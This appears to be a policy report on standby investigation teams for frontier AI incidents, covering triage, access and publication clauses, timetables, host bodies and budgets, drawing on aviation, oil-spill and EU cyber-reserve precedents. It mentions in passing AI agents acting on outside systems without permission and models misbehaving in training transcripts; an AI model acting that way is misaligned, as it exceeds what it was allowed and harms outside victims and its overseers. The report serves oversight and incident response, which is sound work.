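Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) compares the problem of definition to setting a company's cybersecurity alerts. If the definition is too narrow, the company overlooks attacks, and if it is too wide, the security staff waste their time. A definition that is too complicated also helps the attacker, who can carry on while the staff work out whether it applies.

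The two kinds of mistake have different costs. A false alarm wastes a few days of work. A late start can lose evidence for good. So the bar should be very low for saving records, which is cheap, and higher for sending people. A scheme could use three stages:

| Stage | What triggers it | What happens | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Any near-miss or credible outside report | The developer stops deletion and copies records | Host body |
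| Remote triage | A breached safety claim, or an agent acting on an outside system without permission | Two investigators review the first evidence for two days | Host body, on the pair's advice |
| Full call-out | Serious harm, or triage that can't rule out a serious incident | A complete team starts work | Host body, on the team's advice |

Triage reduces the time full teams spend on cases that turn out not to be serious. Developers disclosed about 30 cases between July and October 2026, so a rough assumption is that 100 a year would reach triage. If six of those deserved a six-week investigation, sending a full team to all 100 and withdrawing it after a week when it found nothing serious would take 130 team-weeks a year (6 × 6 + 94). The 94 team-weeks would go to cases that didn't need a full investigation.

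Now suppose that triage recognises 90% of the serious cases and wrongly passes 5% of the others. The host body then sends out about ten full teams a year, roughly half of them unnecessarily. They need about 37 team-weeks:

(5.4 × 6) + (4.7 × 1) = 37.1

Triage itself takes 200 working days a year, which would keep one pair busy about 80% of the time, so the scheme would need a second pair to cover overlaps. The drawback of this saving is that triage misses 0.6 serious incidents a year, or one every 20 months. These error rates are guesses. Drills could provide better estimates, and the host body could have a second pair recheck a random sample of the cases closed at triage.

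If every false alarm or near-miss brings bad publicity or a large bill, developers will record fewer near-misses. The experts at the London meeting favoured compulsory reporting for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near-misses. A standby scheme could go somewhat further by requiring preservation for near-misses while keeping the report confidential and the triage free for the developer.

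Everyone would also need to grade severity the same way. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to set up incident severity scores but list such scores among the areas for future work. Until a common scale exists, the host body would have to write its own and attach worked examples, such as the three cases in the table above.

### The call-out agreement, clause by clause

After a trigger starts the work, the agreement that the developer signed beforehand determines what investigators can do. Nobody has published a standard agreement of this kind, so the terms below are proposals, based mainly on what went wrong or caused arguments in 2026.

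**Access** covers models, logs and staff. The agreement should list the systems that investigators may read directly, without asking the developer to extract each file. It should also set a deadline for letting them query the model involved. If the developer has locked the model away, as OpenAI did, a clause could require it to restore the model on isolated machines within, say, ten days.

Access to staff should include protection for employees who speak to investigators. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking information to an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this. Whoever is right, other employees will now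 think carefully before they talk to an outsider. The agreement should therefore state that listed investigators are an authorised channel, that employees may speak to them without a manager present, and that the company may not punish anyone for an honest answer.

Preservation should begin when the host body gives notice, even if access and scope are still in dispute. The developer would keep everything on an agreed list and tell the host body within hours which items are already lost.

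**Scope** should start from a standard set of questions, including whether the developer's safeguards worked, a subject that OpenAI excluded. Investigators could widen the scope to connected events by giving written reasons. If the developer objected, a referee named in the agreement would decide within two days while work continued. The clause also needs a test of whether the evidence is complete. It could use METR's method of tracing randomly chosen messages to their authors, perhaps requiring that investigators can trace 90 of 100.

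**Confidentiality** is harder, because the developer has a real interest to protect. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that measures under discussion for embedded evaluators included having the laboratory's employees watch them work and barring them from working at another laboratory at the same time. Being watched would make it difficult for evaluators to hold frank interviews. The ban would do little harm if it applied only to individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, a team with one person embedded at Anthropic could not respond to an incident at Google. Using separate staff and storage for each developer would protect secrets while keeping more of the pool available.

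Redaction and publication caused the sharpest dispute. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two said Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have changed by 8 October.

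Both companies gave a different account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, that it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

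The anonymous accounts are hard to check, but Anthropic's stated policy already creates a problem for a registry. Most listed teams will be new to most developers, so if newcomers need approval to publish, a developer can block the report of a backup team that the host body sends because METR is busy. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings. The voluntary accord that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

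A workable clause might let a developer redact only listed categories, such as model architecture, customers' personal data and details that would help somebody repeat an attack. The developer would have five working days to request redactions, and silence would count as consent. A cleared referee would settle disputes, and the report would mark each redaction and indicate whether it affects a conclusion. Some facts will be both trade secrets and evidence of risk, a conflict that one person with knowledge of past dealings described to Reuters. In these difficult cases, the referee could let the investigators publish the conclusion and reserve the supporting detail for a regulator. Readers would have to accept some findings on trust, but that is better than not getting them.

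**Liability** terms should protect investigators from lawsuits over honest findings, but hold them responsible for careless handling of evidence. The card industry's minimum of $5 million in insurance would cover a leaked report but probably only a tiny part of the loss from stolen frontier weights, which is another reason to keep the weights in the developer's building. The terms should also deal with companies that never signed, since a victim among them could sue over what investigators do with its logs.

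**Price** is the easiest clause to settle. A fixed daily rate, with computing billed at cost, removes the need to negotiate. The rate should not depend on the findings, and the developer should keep paying it while investigators wait for records, so that slow cooperation costs the developer money.

### A realistic timetable

Xiyue divides the first 72 hours of a response into preserving evidence (hours 0–6), checking the laboratory's account (6–24), detailed assessment by experts and decisions by officials (24–48), and public communication (48–72). The post is an early-stage proposal that invites criticism, and parts of it look optimistic. For example, the laboratory would try to find out in the first six hours whether the behaviour is reliably reproducible, but rare behaviour can take hundreds of runs to appear. The order is sound, though, especially the rule of saving evidence before explaining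 it, because first explanations can be wrong, and Anthropic had to revise its first explanation of its own incidents.

The timetable below keeps that order and adjusts the pace to match what METR managed at OpenAI. Hour 0 is the call-out, which may come days or months after the incident began.

| Time | What the developer does | What the outside team does | What others can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
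| Hours 0–6 | Stops deletion, contains the agents, names a contact | Accepts the call, checks for conflicts, tests remote access | That an incident is under investigation |
| Hours 6–24 | Supplies the first transcripts, logs and settings | Starts the two-day remote triage and lists missing evidence | Which models took part and whether any agents are still active |
| Hours 24–72 | Provides staff for interviews and isolated machines | Finishes triage and, if a full call-out follows, arrives on site, interviews staff and starts AI-assisted reading | First findings, with the gaps stated |
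| Days 4–30 | Fills the gaps and requests redactions | Tests completeness, reconstructs events, reruns the model | A preliminary factual report |
| Months 2–6 | Supplies checkpoints and training records | Tests possible causes and the developer's fixes | A report on root causes |

Three days is long enough to warn other companies and identify the models, but probably not to explain what happened, given how long METR waited for fuller transcripts at OpenAI. METR published 28 days after reaching agreement with the company, so 30 days for a preliminary report is demanding but possible.

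Root causes take longer to establish because investigators may have to find out which part of training produced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported, and suggests that narrower ones could give the public basic facts sooner. Setting two publication dates from the start would stop a developer from treating the first report as final.

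Accountable officials, rather than investigators, should decide how to respond to an investigation's findings. As Xiyue argues, experts can say how likely an exploit is to spread, but officials have to decide whether to halt a model or warn a foreign government. In a registry scheme, the triage pair would send its assessment to a named official at the end of its two days, stating its confidence in each conclusion and any points on which its members disagree.

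### How fast other investigators arrive

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) keeps a rotating "Go Team" of specialists on call around the clock. When a container ship brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore early on 26 March 2024, investigators arrived the same day. They reached East Palestine, Ohio, the day after a train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed there on the evening of 3 February 2023.

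The United Nations Disaster Assessment and Coordination (UNDAC) system sends teams of trained emergency managers to countries hit by disasters. The UN needs a request from the affected government or from its own senior official in the country. It says a team can deploy anywhere in the world within 12 to 48 hours, which is a standard, not an average of measured times.

| | Start of work | First factual report | Final report |
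|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, Baltimore bridge | Same day | 49 days | About 20 months |
| NTSB, East Palestine | Next day | 20 days | About 17 months |
| UNDAC standard | 12–48 hours | Assessments during the mission | Not its task |
| METR at OpenAI | 9 days after OpenAI recognised its role | 37 days after recognition | Root cause outside its scope |

Once it had an agreement, METR began work within hours and published its main report sooner than the NTSB published its preliminary report on the bridge. The dates are only loosely comparable, because the NTSB had wreckage to recover and its preliminary reports give facts without conclusions.

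The biggest difference is that the NTSB doesn't have to negotiate for access at the start. Federal law lets its investigators enter an accident site, inspect records and issue subpoenas. Companies can supply technical experts, but they don't write the conclusions. The law also bars the use of the Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to fight over the wording. A US statute could give AI investigations the same protection, which might reduce some disputes over publication and privilege.

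UNDAC is closer to the voluntary AI arrangements of 2026. Its teams are trained and ready, and a government can still keep them out.

### Delays that money cannot remove

More money would have saved very little time in the Hugging Face case, because the delays came from late recognition, agreeing on terms and incomplete records. Money matters more when incidents overlap, as they did that summer. A second team on retainer might have started on Anthropic's incidents while METR was still working on OpenAI's.

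| Delay | What would shorten it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| No qualified team is free | Money for retainers | Conflicts of interest |
| AI tools read the evidence too slowly | Money for reserved computing | The developer's permission to use a model |
| The parties are still negotiating | An agreement signed in advance | Developers that never signed |
| Comments on the draft are late | A contractual deadline | Genuine disputes over secrets |
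| The developer refuses entry or withholds records | Legal power to demand them | Court challenges |
| A victim or cloud company holds the logs | Its consent, or legal power | Foreign law |
| Nobody has noticed the incident | Better monitoring | Behaviour that monitors miss |

An agreement signed in advance can save negotiating time, but a developer that breaks it faces only a claim for breach of contract, and the evidence might be gone before a court hears the case. A public register of refusals would add some pressure, but only legal authority would work against a developer determined to keep outsiders away.

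Ortega's proposal would give a government agency such authority. The agency could demand documents, extensive access to query the system and some access to its internals, then require every relevant developer to adopt the resulting safety changes. Listed teams could investigate on the agency's behalf. No US agency appears to have this power over frontier AI in late 2026, and the October practices are voluntary.

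### Testing readiness

The experts at the London meeting thought that much of the current response capacity existed only on paper. Staff may have trained so long ago that they have forgotten the procedure, or the procedure may be out of date because AI has changed. The Future Society contrasts this with aviation and nuclear safety, where simulated emergencies are compulsory and routine. The report gives no count of untested plans, so the claim rests on the experts' informed opinion.

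The cheapest test is a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an invented incident. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two on AI, described in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. They brought together companies, federal agencies and international participants, and the second tested a draft of CISA's playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. Tabletop exercises are good at exposing confusion about who decides what, but they can't show whether a login works or how long it takes to copy a petabyte of logs. CISA also designed these two around cyber incidents and information sharing, not forensic work on a misbehaving model.

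NIST's planned community of AI incident management specialists could hold more exercises, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists developers' incident readiness as an area for new resources.

Unannounced call-outs test more. The host body would ring a listed team at an inconvenient hour and ask it to begin. The developer would hand over old transcripts in which somebody had hidden a few episodes of misbehaviour, and load a harmless model onto the reserved machines. The host body would record when:

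- the team answered;
- it passed the conflict check;
- it opened the first transcript;
- it ran its first query on the model;
- it had a demonstrably complete set of records.

Mobilisation time is the time to the third event. The last event deserves equal attention, because a fast start, such as METR's at OpenAI, doesn't guarantee complete records.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a team is reliable. If a team passes four out of four, its true success rate could still be as low as 47%, at the 95% confidence level. Twenty passes out of twenty raise that lower bound to 86%. No team could do 20 full drills a year, but it could answer 20 short test calls, and the host body could combine the results of full drills across teams. The host body should also publish failures, and if a registry has none, its drills are probably too easy.

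### The vaccine plant that was ready on paper

The US government learned in 2021 that a reservation can be worth little. In 2012 it had signed a long-term contract with Emergent BioSolutions to have a plant in Baltimore ready to make vaccines in a pandemic. When Covid-19 arrived, the government placed a $628 million order, mostly to reserve space there. The plant was soon making ingredients for both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines.

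In early 2021 ingredients from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's, ruining up to 15 million doses. Production stopped in April at the Food and Drug Administration's request and resumed only in late July. The government ended the contract that November. In 2022 congressional investigators concluded that poor quality control had wasted nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

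In June 2020 a federal manufacturing expert had warned that the plant would need close monitoring, partly because it lacked enough trained staff. The government had bought floor space and equipment, but the plant had little experience of making vaccines on the scale the emergency required.

An AI scheme could fail in ways similar to Emergent, although vaccine production is very different from reading transcripts and Emergent had to scale up two new products at once, very quickly. A provider might reserve enough chips but have nobody on duty who can load a frontier model onto them. Evidence from two developers could also get mixed up on one cluster, as the two vaccines did. A contract can guard against both failures by tying part of the retainer to a full annual drill with the staff and machines that would do the real work, and by including two simultaneous incidents in some drills.

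## Who runs the registry and who pays for it

If retainers depend on passing drills, the registry's host body has to run the drills and withhold payment from providers that fail. It also decides who gets help first when two incidents overlap. It needs a steady income because most of its costs arise whether or not an incident occurs.

### Four possible hosts

| Host | Authority over developers | Speed | Independence | Access to secrets | Survival of budget cuts |
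|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Strongest, if a law grants it | Fast with its own staff, slow if it must hire first | Good towards developers, weaker towards politicians | Best, including classified material | Poor on yearly appropriations |
| Industry association | Only what members accept | Fast | Weakest | Good, though members may fear rivals | Good while large members stay |
| Independent non-profit | Only by contract | Fast | Good if no developer or donor dominates | Depends on its security record | Depends on how long funders commit |
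| International body | Depends on each government | Slow without advance consent | Good towards any one company | Weakest | Many payers, but exposed if a large one leaves |

A government agency is the only one of the four that could compel an unwilling developer to grant access, but a change of government or a budget dispute may interrupt its work. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated major cyber incidents for the US government. It was examining hacks of American telephone companies when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members in January 2025. That autumn a federal shutdown lasted 43 days, almost as long as the time between the last attack in the Hugging Face case and METR's report. Agencies can keep some emergency staff at work during a shutdown, but they may be unable to sign new contracts.

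Industry associations can be tough on their members. US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, to inspect their plants. They put up with its criticism partly because an accident at one plant would hurt them all and partly because its ratings affect their insurance premiums. The institute keeps most of its findings confidential, which may help plants improve but would not satisfy a company attacked by somebody else's AI agent. If the Frontier Model Forum hosted the registry, it would face the same problem, and it would have no leverage over developers that never joined.

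An independent non-profit could start soonest, because it needs only money and signed agreements. It should not be one of the listed investigators, since it would then assign work to itself and judge its own drills. That rules out METR as host unless METR gives up investigating.

An international body makes sense for incidents that cross borders, but US developers and the US government would probably resist sending it model weights or details of dangerous capabilities. Its income could also be at risk, even with many member states. The World Health Organization had to cut its planned 2026–27 budget by about a fifth after the United States, its largest contributor, announced that it would leave.

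The most practical arrangement is probably to start with a non-profit that keeps the list and holds the contracts, and have Congress give a government agency the power to order an investigation. The list would then survive a government shutdown, and the agency could use its power without first building a pool of investigators. International bodies could agree on common standards for teams, so that a country without its own registry could borrow a team.

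### Whether a government team could do the work itself

FedRAMP, the US programme that checks the security of cloud services, uses private assessors because the government could not check so many services itself. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, doubts that this reasoning applies to frontier AI, which has roughly five developers. A government team might be quicker to set up than a certified private market, and would be more independent because the companies it assessed would not pay it. It would also be closer to classified information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

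Khan's argument is about routine assessment, but it is stronger for incidents. On the assumptions used earlier to size the registry, six investigations a year would occupy an average of only 0.69 teams. ARI, the advocacy group whose blueprint has government examiners go first, expects the government to run short of capacity before it runs short of competence. Continuous examination of every developer could overwhelm the government's examiners, but six incidents a year probably would not.

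The main objection is that the government can't recruit the staff it needs. Khan acknowledges that the scarce experts such a team needs can earn more in industry, and that the faster hiring rules OpenAI has proposed would not close the pay gap. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory, which might help. Many recruits would still come from the developers and might hope to return, so the agency would need rules on recusal and cooling-off periods.

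Current proposals for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would give it enough posts for two investigation teams of six. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends 184 staff, of which the two teams would make up only 7%, and at least $84 million a year. It reports that the America First Policy Institute suggested $50–100 million, and Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million. IFP's figures come to about $457,000 per post, which has to cover computing and offices as well as salaries. It will be harder to find a dozen people with the right experience who will accept the pay.

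IFP considers CAISI's autonomy more important than its size. It wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior official, place its own staff inside the companies and organise a group of outside evaluators. That group could become a registry if someone added emergency contracts.

CAISI could also lend its model testers to an investigation, so it wouldn't need staff who sat idle between incidents. But under OpenAI's June 2026 policy proposal, which Khan examines, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, and a developer could release a model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. If a serious incident at one company took testers away from evaluating another company's model, that model could therefore be released without being evaluated. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a limited extension instead.

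A government team would also have a conflict of interest if it had tested the model that later went wrong. One or two government teams backed by private teams on retainer would deal with both problems and be quicker to build than a registry that relied entirely on a new private market.

### Six ways to pay

| Method | Who bears the cost | Effect on independence | Is money available on the first day? |
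|---|---|---|---|
| Public appropriation | Taxpayers | Protects against developers, not politicians | Yes, if legislators have already voted it |
| Levy on developers | All covered developers | Good if the host chooses the team | Yes, once the fund has a balance |
| Mandatory retainers | Each developer, for its own cover | Poor if the developer can drop a critical team | Yes, but perhaps not for victims |
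| Insurance | Policyholders, through premiums | The insurer may want findings that limit its payout | Only if the policy clearly covers the event |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Good, unless donors hold shares in developers | Yes, while grants last |
| Recovery from the responsible firm | The firm that caused the incident | Good if someone else pays the team first | No |

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) makes the most specific proposal for a levy. It starts with the example of an 1865 boiler explosion at a German brewery, which led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an inspection association, the forerunner of today's TÜV inspection bodies. Frontier developers would similarly pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. In mid-2025, this came to about $10–50 million for each of the largest companies.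 An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors.

The fund is for routine assessments, but a small share of its income could pay for a standby scheme. Basing contributions on capital spending is a weakness, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from cloud companies, and part of the contribution might fall on the owner of the data centre instead of the developer. A charge on the computing used to train and run frontier models would be harder to avoid, though someone would have to audit that use. Contributions would also need to be compulsory, or a developer could stop paying after a report it disliked.

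Insurance already pays for many ordinary cyber investigations, often by firms on the insurer's approved list. Koivula and Tlaie think insurers could also reward assessments with lower premiums, but they note that severe AI risks are hard to insure because they are systemic and global. If one model fails at thousands of customers at once, the claims arrive together. An insurer may also need weeks to decide whether a policy covers an agent that acted without instructions, and a team can't wait that long to be paid.

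Philanthropy could pay for the first year or two, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable to support the field permanently. A standby team is particularly awkward for a donor to keep funding because it has few results to report in a year with few incidents.

Making the responsible firm pay is fair, but identifying it takes time, and it may dispute the bill. This approach works only alongside a fund that can pay first.

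### Oil spills: contracts in advance and a fund for emergencies

The United States combined retainers, a levy and cost recovery after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. Clean-up equipment had arrived late and there was far too little of it. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, oil tankers need a response plan approved by the Coast Guard to operate in US waters, and oil terminals and offshore platforms need plans too.

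The plan must cover a worst-case spill, which for a tanker means losing its entire cargo in bad weather. The operator must show, by contract or another approved method, that private crews and equipment are available to respond to such a spill as far as practicable. It must also name a "qualified individual", available around the clock, who can hire the contractors and commit the company's money. Many frontier AI developers presumably have someone on call, but that person may not have the authority to admit outside investigators overnight.

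The Coast Guard's rules set planning times for three waves of equipment. In busy ports these are 12, 36 and 60 hours after discovery of the spill, and along most of the coast they are 24, 48 and 72 hours. Salvage specialists must plan to give a remote assessment within an hour and, close to shore, to begin one on site within six. These times are planning standards, not guarantees of performance.

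Oil companies pooled much of the cost by setting up the Marine Spill Response Corporation, a non-profit with its own ships and equipment, which they pay for through dues to a separate association. Commercial contractors compete with it. The Coast Guard classifies contractors by how much oil they can handle in each area and how quickly, so its list of them is similar to the registry proposed for AI. The law also shields responders from most claims over the clean-up unless they were grossly negligent, and makes the polluter liable for the damage instead.

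The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for the response to an oil spill when nobody knows who caused it, or when the polluter can't or won't act. Its emergency portion receives $50 million a year, which officials can spend without waiting for Congress. If that runs out, they can draw up to $100 million more from the main fund. The federal official in charge of the response can hire contractors immediately, and the fund's managers later bill the company responsible. The law usually caps the company's liability, but removes the cap for gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules. A victim who gets no settlement from the company within 90 days can claim from the fund.

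Most of the fund's income has come from a tax on oil, recently nine cents a barrel. Congress has let the tax lapse more than once, including from the end of 1994 until 2006. The fund could keep paying because it had built up a balance, which is a strong argument for giving an AI scheme a reserve as well as a yearly income.

The largest test was the Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. BP's response plan, which a federal regulator had approved, discussed walruses, although none live in the Gulf, and listed a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. In the plan, BP claimed access to equipment that could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. Skimmers recovered roughly 150,000 barrels over the whole spill, about 3% of the 4.9 million that the government estimated had escaped. The requirement to sign contracts produced a plan, but nobody checked closely enough whether the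 plan would work.

The fund did better, paying government responders while officials billed BP, which paid. Even so, the emergency money nearly ran out within two months, and Congress had to pass a law in June 2010 to allow further advances. Tanker spills have become much smaller since 1990, but the 1990 act also required double hulls, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from standby crews.

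Two parts of the regime would transfer well to AI. One is the rule that a company can't operate until it has arranged its cover, which would require a call-out agreement from developers that would otherwise never sign one. The other is the emergency fund, which would let a host body help a victim before anyone knew whose agent was responsible.

A company that spills oil can choose its own clean-up crew with little harm, because the crew doesn't judge the company. AI investigators do judge the developer, so the developer should pay into the scheme and let the host choose the team. Regulators would also need to define a worst case for AI, equivalent to a tanker spilling its full cargo. It could perhaps be an incident that involves the developer's largest model, thousands of agents and several outside victims.

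### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve: public money and convertible days

The EU uses public money to pay for cyber responders in advance. The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of incident response services from private companies. In August 2025 the European Commission put ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in charge of the reserve. The Commission says ENISA has €36 million to spend over three years. That averages €12 million a year, a large sum for an agency whose own budget was about €27 million in 2025.

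Under the act, published on EUR-Lex, a member state sends its request to ENISA through a national contact point. The request describes the damage, the help needed and what the country has already done to limit the effects. ENISA must reply with a decision within 48 hours, but the act requires responders only to be able to provide the service "within a short timeframe". An AI scheme would need a shorter deadline for the decision, since waiting 48 hours would use up most of a three-day response.

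When several requests arrive together, ENISA ranks them by the severity of the incident, the importance of the organisation affected, the risk of spread across borders, and the efforts of the country asking for help. If requests rank equally, those from member states take priority over those from other users. An AI host body would need similar rules, preferably giving extra weight to requests where evidence is about to be lost.

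The provider then works under an agreement with the user. The agreement is based on a template prepared by ENISA and includes terms on liability. The Commission, ENISA and the users accept no contractual liability for damage that the services cause to third parties. The user must report on the results and lessons within two months after the support ends.

Providers must show technical skill, protect confidential evidence and avoid conflicts of interest. They also need security clearance where a member state requires it. All selected providers have passed a check on who owns and controls them, according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*.

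The most useful feature for an AI scheme is that unused incident response can be converted into preparedness work, such as exercises or training. Companies must state in their bids how this would be done. The scheme therefore produces something even in a year with few incidents, which makes the next budget easier to defend. The host would have to hold back enough days for an emergency late in the year, because demand for training could otherwise use them up by autumn.

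Much of such a budget can go to preparation. ENISA provided 145 support services in 2025, according to DCOD's *Rapport annuel consolidé 2025 de l'ENISA* (2026). They included 75 penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system with the owner's permission, 23 exercises and 16 incident retainers. Tests and exercises made up 68% of the total. The count may include services from the Cybersecurity Support Action, an older ENISA scheme, so it doesn't show how the Reserve alone performed.

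An AI registry couldn't switch its spare response days to other work so freely, because a team that tested a developer's defences shouldn't later investigate why those defences failed. Exercises and trial transfers of evidence would be safer uses of the time.

Little information is public about the Reserve's use in actual emergencies. *Is any non-EU country eligible to receive support*, from ENISA, says the Reserve was first deployed to Moldova in September 2025, a month after the agency took charge. *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine* reports that ENISA told Pisonero Hernández in May 2026 that it could not disclose the services provided or who had used them. This secrecy protects victims, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing how quickly responders arrived or whether they helped. The Commission must publish an evaluation by 5 February 2027 that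 covers average response and deployment times and the percentage of services converted. That evaluation would be worth reading before copying the model for an AI scheme.

In a 2026 ENISA exercise that simulated attacks on transport authorities and ticketing, participants had to request help through the Reserve's real procedure for the first time (Digital Watch, *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*).

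The scheme also shows why an international host should settle eligibility in advance. A non-member country can use the Reserve only if it has a suitable agreement with the EU, has taken adequate steps to prepare and fits the EU's wider foreign policy. The Council of the EU then authorises support for at most a year at a time. Ukraine became eligible in June 2026 (Help Net Security, *Ukraine can now tap EU cyber support during major attacks*, 2026), about a month after the date on the draft decision. Although that is quick for a decision by 27 governments, a month's wait would be much too long once an incident had begun.

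At an assumed €1,500 a day, the Reserve's €12 million a year buys 8,000 expert days, or about 36 people working full time. That could help greatly in a few separate incidents, but it would meet little of the need if an attack hit most of the EU at once. ComplexDiscovery, a trade site, calls the sum "more symbolic than structural" and compares it with the estimated $10 billion in damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Reserve pays for responders, not for damage.

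### The price of capacity that may stay idle

A quiet year costs money even when some of the time goes to useful work. The EU agreed on a price for idle capacity in 2023, when it signed contracts with vaccine makers under a scheme called EU FAB. The companies keep factories ready to make up to 325 million doses a year in a health emergency, for up to €160 million a year:

€160 million / 325 million doses = about €0.49 a dose

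The fee pays only for availability, so governments would have to buy the vaccines separately. The EU reportedly paid between €15.50 and €19.50 for each dose of Pfizer's Covid vaccine under its 2021 contract, and the yearly reservation fee is about 3% of that price.

Reserving a team of AI investigators would probably cost a larger share of its full price than reserving a vaccine factory. The factory can make other products between emergencies, and its owner can plan around the reservation. Investigators have other work too, but dropping it within hours could upset their clients, and there are few people to replace them. Computing is more like a vaccine factory, because someone else can use the machines until an incident occurs.

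Idle capacity also needs funding every year. The EU has a separate disaster reserve, rescEU, which includes firefighting aircraft and medical stockpiles. The European Court of Auditors found in *The Union Civil Protection Mechanism's rescEU reserve* (2026) that the reserve had provided valuable support, but that a deadline for spending pandemic recovery money had hampered planning. A one-off grant can buy servers for an AI scheme, but somebody still has to pay for maintenance and staff after the grant ends.

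### A yearly budget

The budget below uses the numbers from earlier sections: six listed teams, two triage pairs and enough compute for the transcripts of a case as large as the Hugging Face one. The prices are assumptions, not supplier quotes.

| Fixed cost | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retainers | Six teams of six people; each person costs $400,000 a year, and the retainer is 20% of that | $2.9 million |
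| Triage | Two pairs employed full time at $400,000 a person | $1.6 million |
| Reserved compute | Two clusters of 160 AI chips, from different providers; full rental is $3 per chip-hour, and priority access costs 25% of that | $2.1 million |
| Administration | Eight staff at $250,000, plus $1 million for vetting, lawyers and security tests | $3.0 million |
| Drills | One full drill per team at $150,000 | $0.9 million |
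| **Total** | | **$10.5 million** |

Call-outs cost extra. A team of six working for six weeks at $3,000 per person per day costs $540,000. Computing might add $400,000, roughly the value of the credits METR used at OpenAI, and travel and legal work another $60,000, so a full investigation costs about $1 million. If the team withdraws after a week because the incident was not serious, the cost might be $150,000.

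The triage system described earlier would send out 5.4 teams a year to serious incidents and 4.7 to false alarms:

(5.4 × $1 million) + (4.7 × $150,000) = $6.1 million

The scheme would then cost about $16.6 million a year, a fifth of the budget that IFP recommends for CAISI. If a full investigation cost twice the estimate, the total would rise to $22 million. Five developers splitting the $16.6 million equally would pay $3.3 million each, a third of the lowest contribution in Koivula and Tlaie's proposal.

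It would be fairer to split the costs. All developers could pay the fixed costs through a levy, because they all benefit from having the teams available. The developer responsible for a serious incident could reimburse the cost of investigating it. The levy should also cover false alarms.

The host would also need cash to pay teams before it recovered any of the cost. If serious incidents occur independently at an average of 5.4 a year, there will be nine or fewer in about 95% of years. An opening balance of $10 million would pay for nine full investigations and several false alarms. It could come from a grant or a public appropriation, since a levy takes time to collect.

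### When readiness pays for itself

Readiness is worth its cost when

N × L > F

where *N* is the expected number of serious incidents a year in which the scheme acts, *L* is the average loss it avoids in each by being ready, and *F* is its fixed yearly cost. The cost of investigating drops out if someone would have carried out the same investigation anyway, only later.

If *F* is $10.5 million and *N* is 5.4, readiness has to prevent an average loss of at least $1.9 million per incident. The table changes one assumption at a time.

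| Change | Fixed yearly cost | Loss to avoid per incident |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10.5 million | $1.9 million |
| Two serious incidents a year instead of six | $10.5 million | $5.8 million |
| Twelve serious incidents a year | $10.5 million | $1.0 million |
| Readiness helps in only half the cases | $10.5 million | $3.9 million |
| Three listed teams instead of six | $8.6 million | $1.6 million |
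| Retainers at 50% of a team's cost instead of 20% | $14.8 million | $2.7 million |
| Clusters reserved at full price | $16.8 million | $3.1 million |
| Administration costs twice as much | $13.5 million | $2.5 million |

The number of incidents is the most important of these inputs and the least certain. Halving the number of teams would save surprisingly little and would greatly increase the chance that no team is free. Twelve incidents a year would probably require more teams, so the figure of $1.0 million is somewhat too low. A mistake about idle computers would cost the most.

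If nobody would have investigated without the scheme, the investigations and false alarms also count as extra costs, and the loss the scheme must avoid rises to $3.1 million per incident.

Readiness is unlikely to save that much on an ordinary data breach. IBM's yearly survey put the average cost of a breach at about $4.4 million in 2025. Saving that $1.9 million would mean preventing more than 40% of the loss, and much of the damage happens before any investigator arrives. If AI incidents are no worse than ordinary breaches, a scheme of this size probably costs more than it saves.

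The financial case therefore depends on occasionally preventing a large loss. If each call-out has a 5% chance of preventing a $40 million loss, it is worth $2 million on average, just enough to break even. Investigators could prevent such a loss by finding a second group of agents still at work, or a fault that other developers share.

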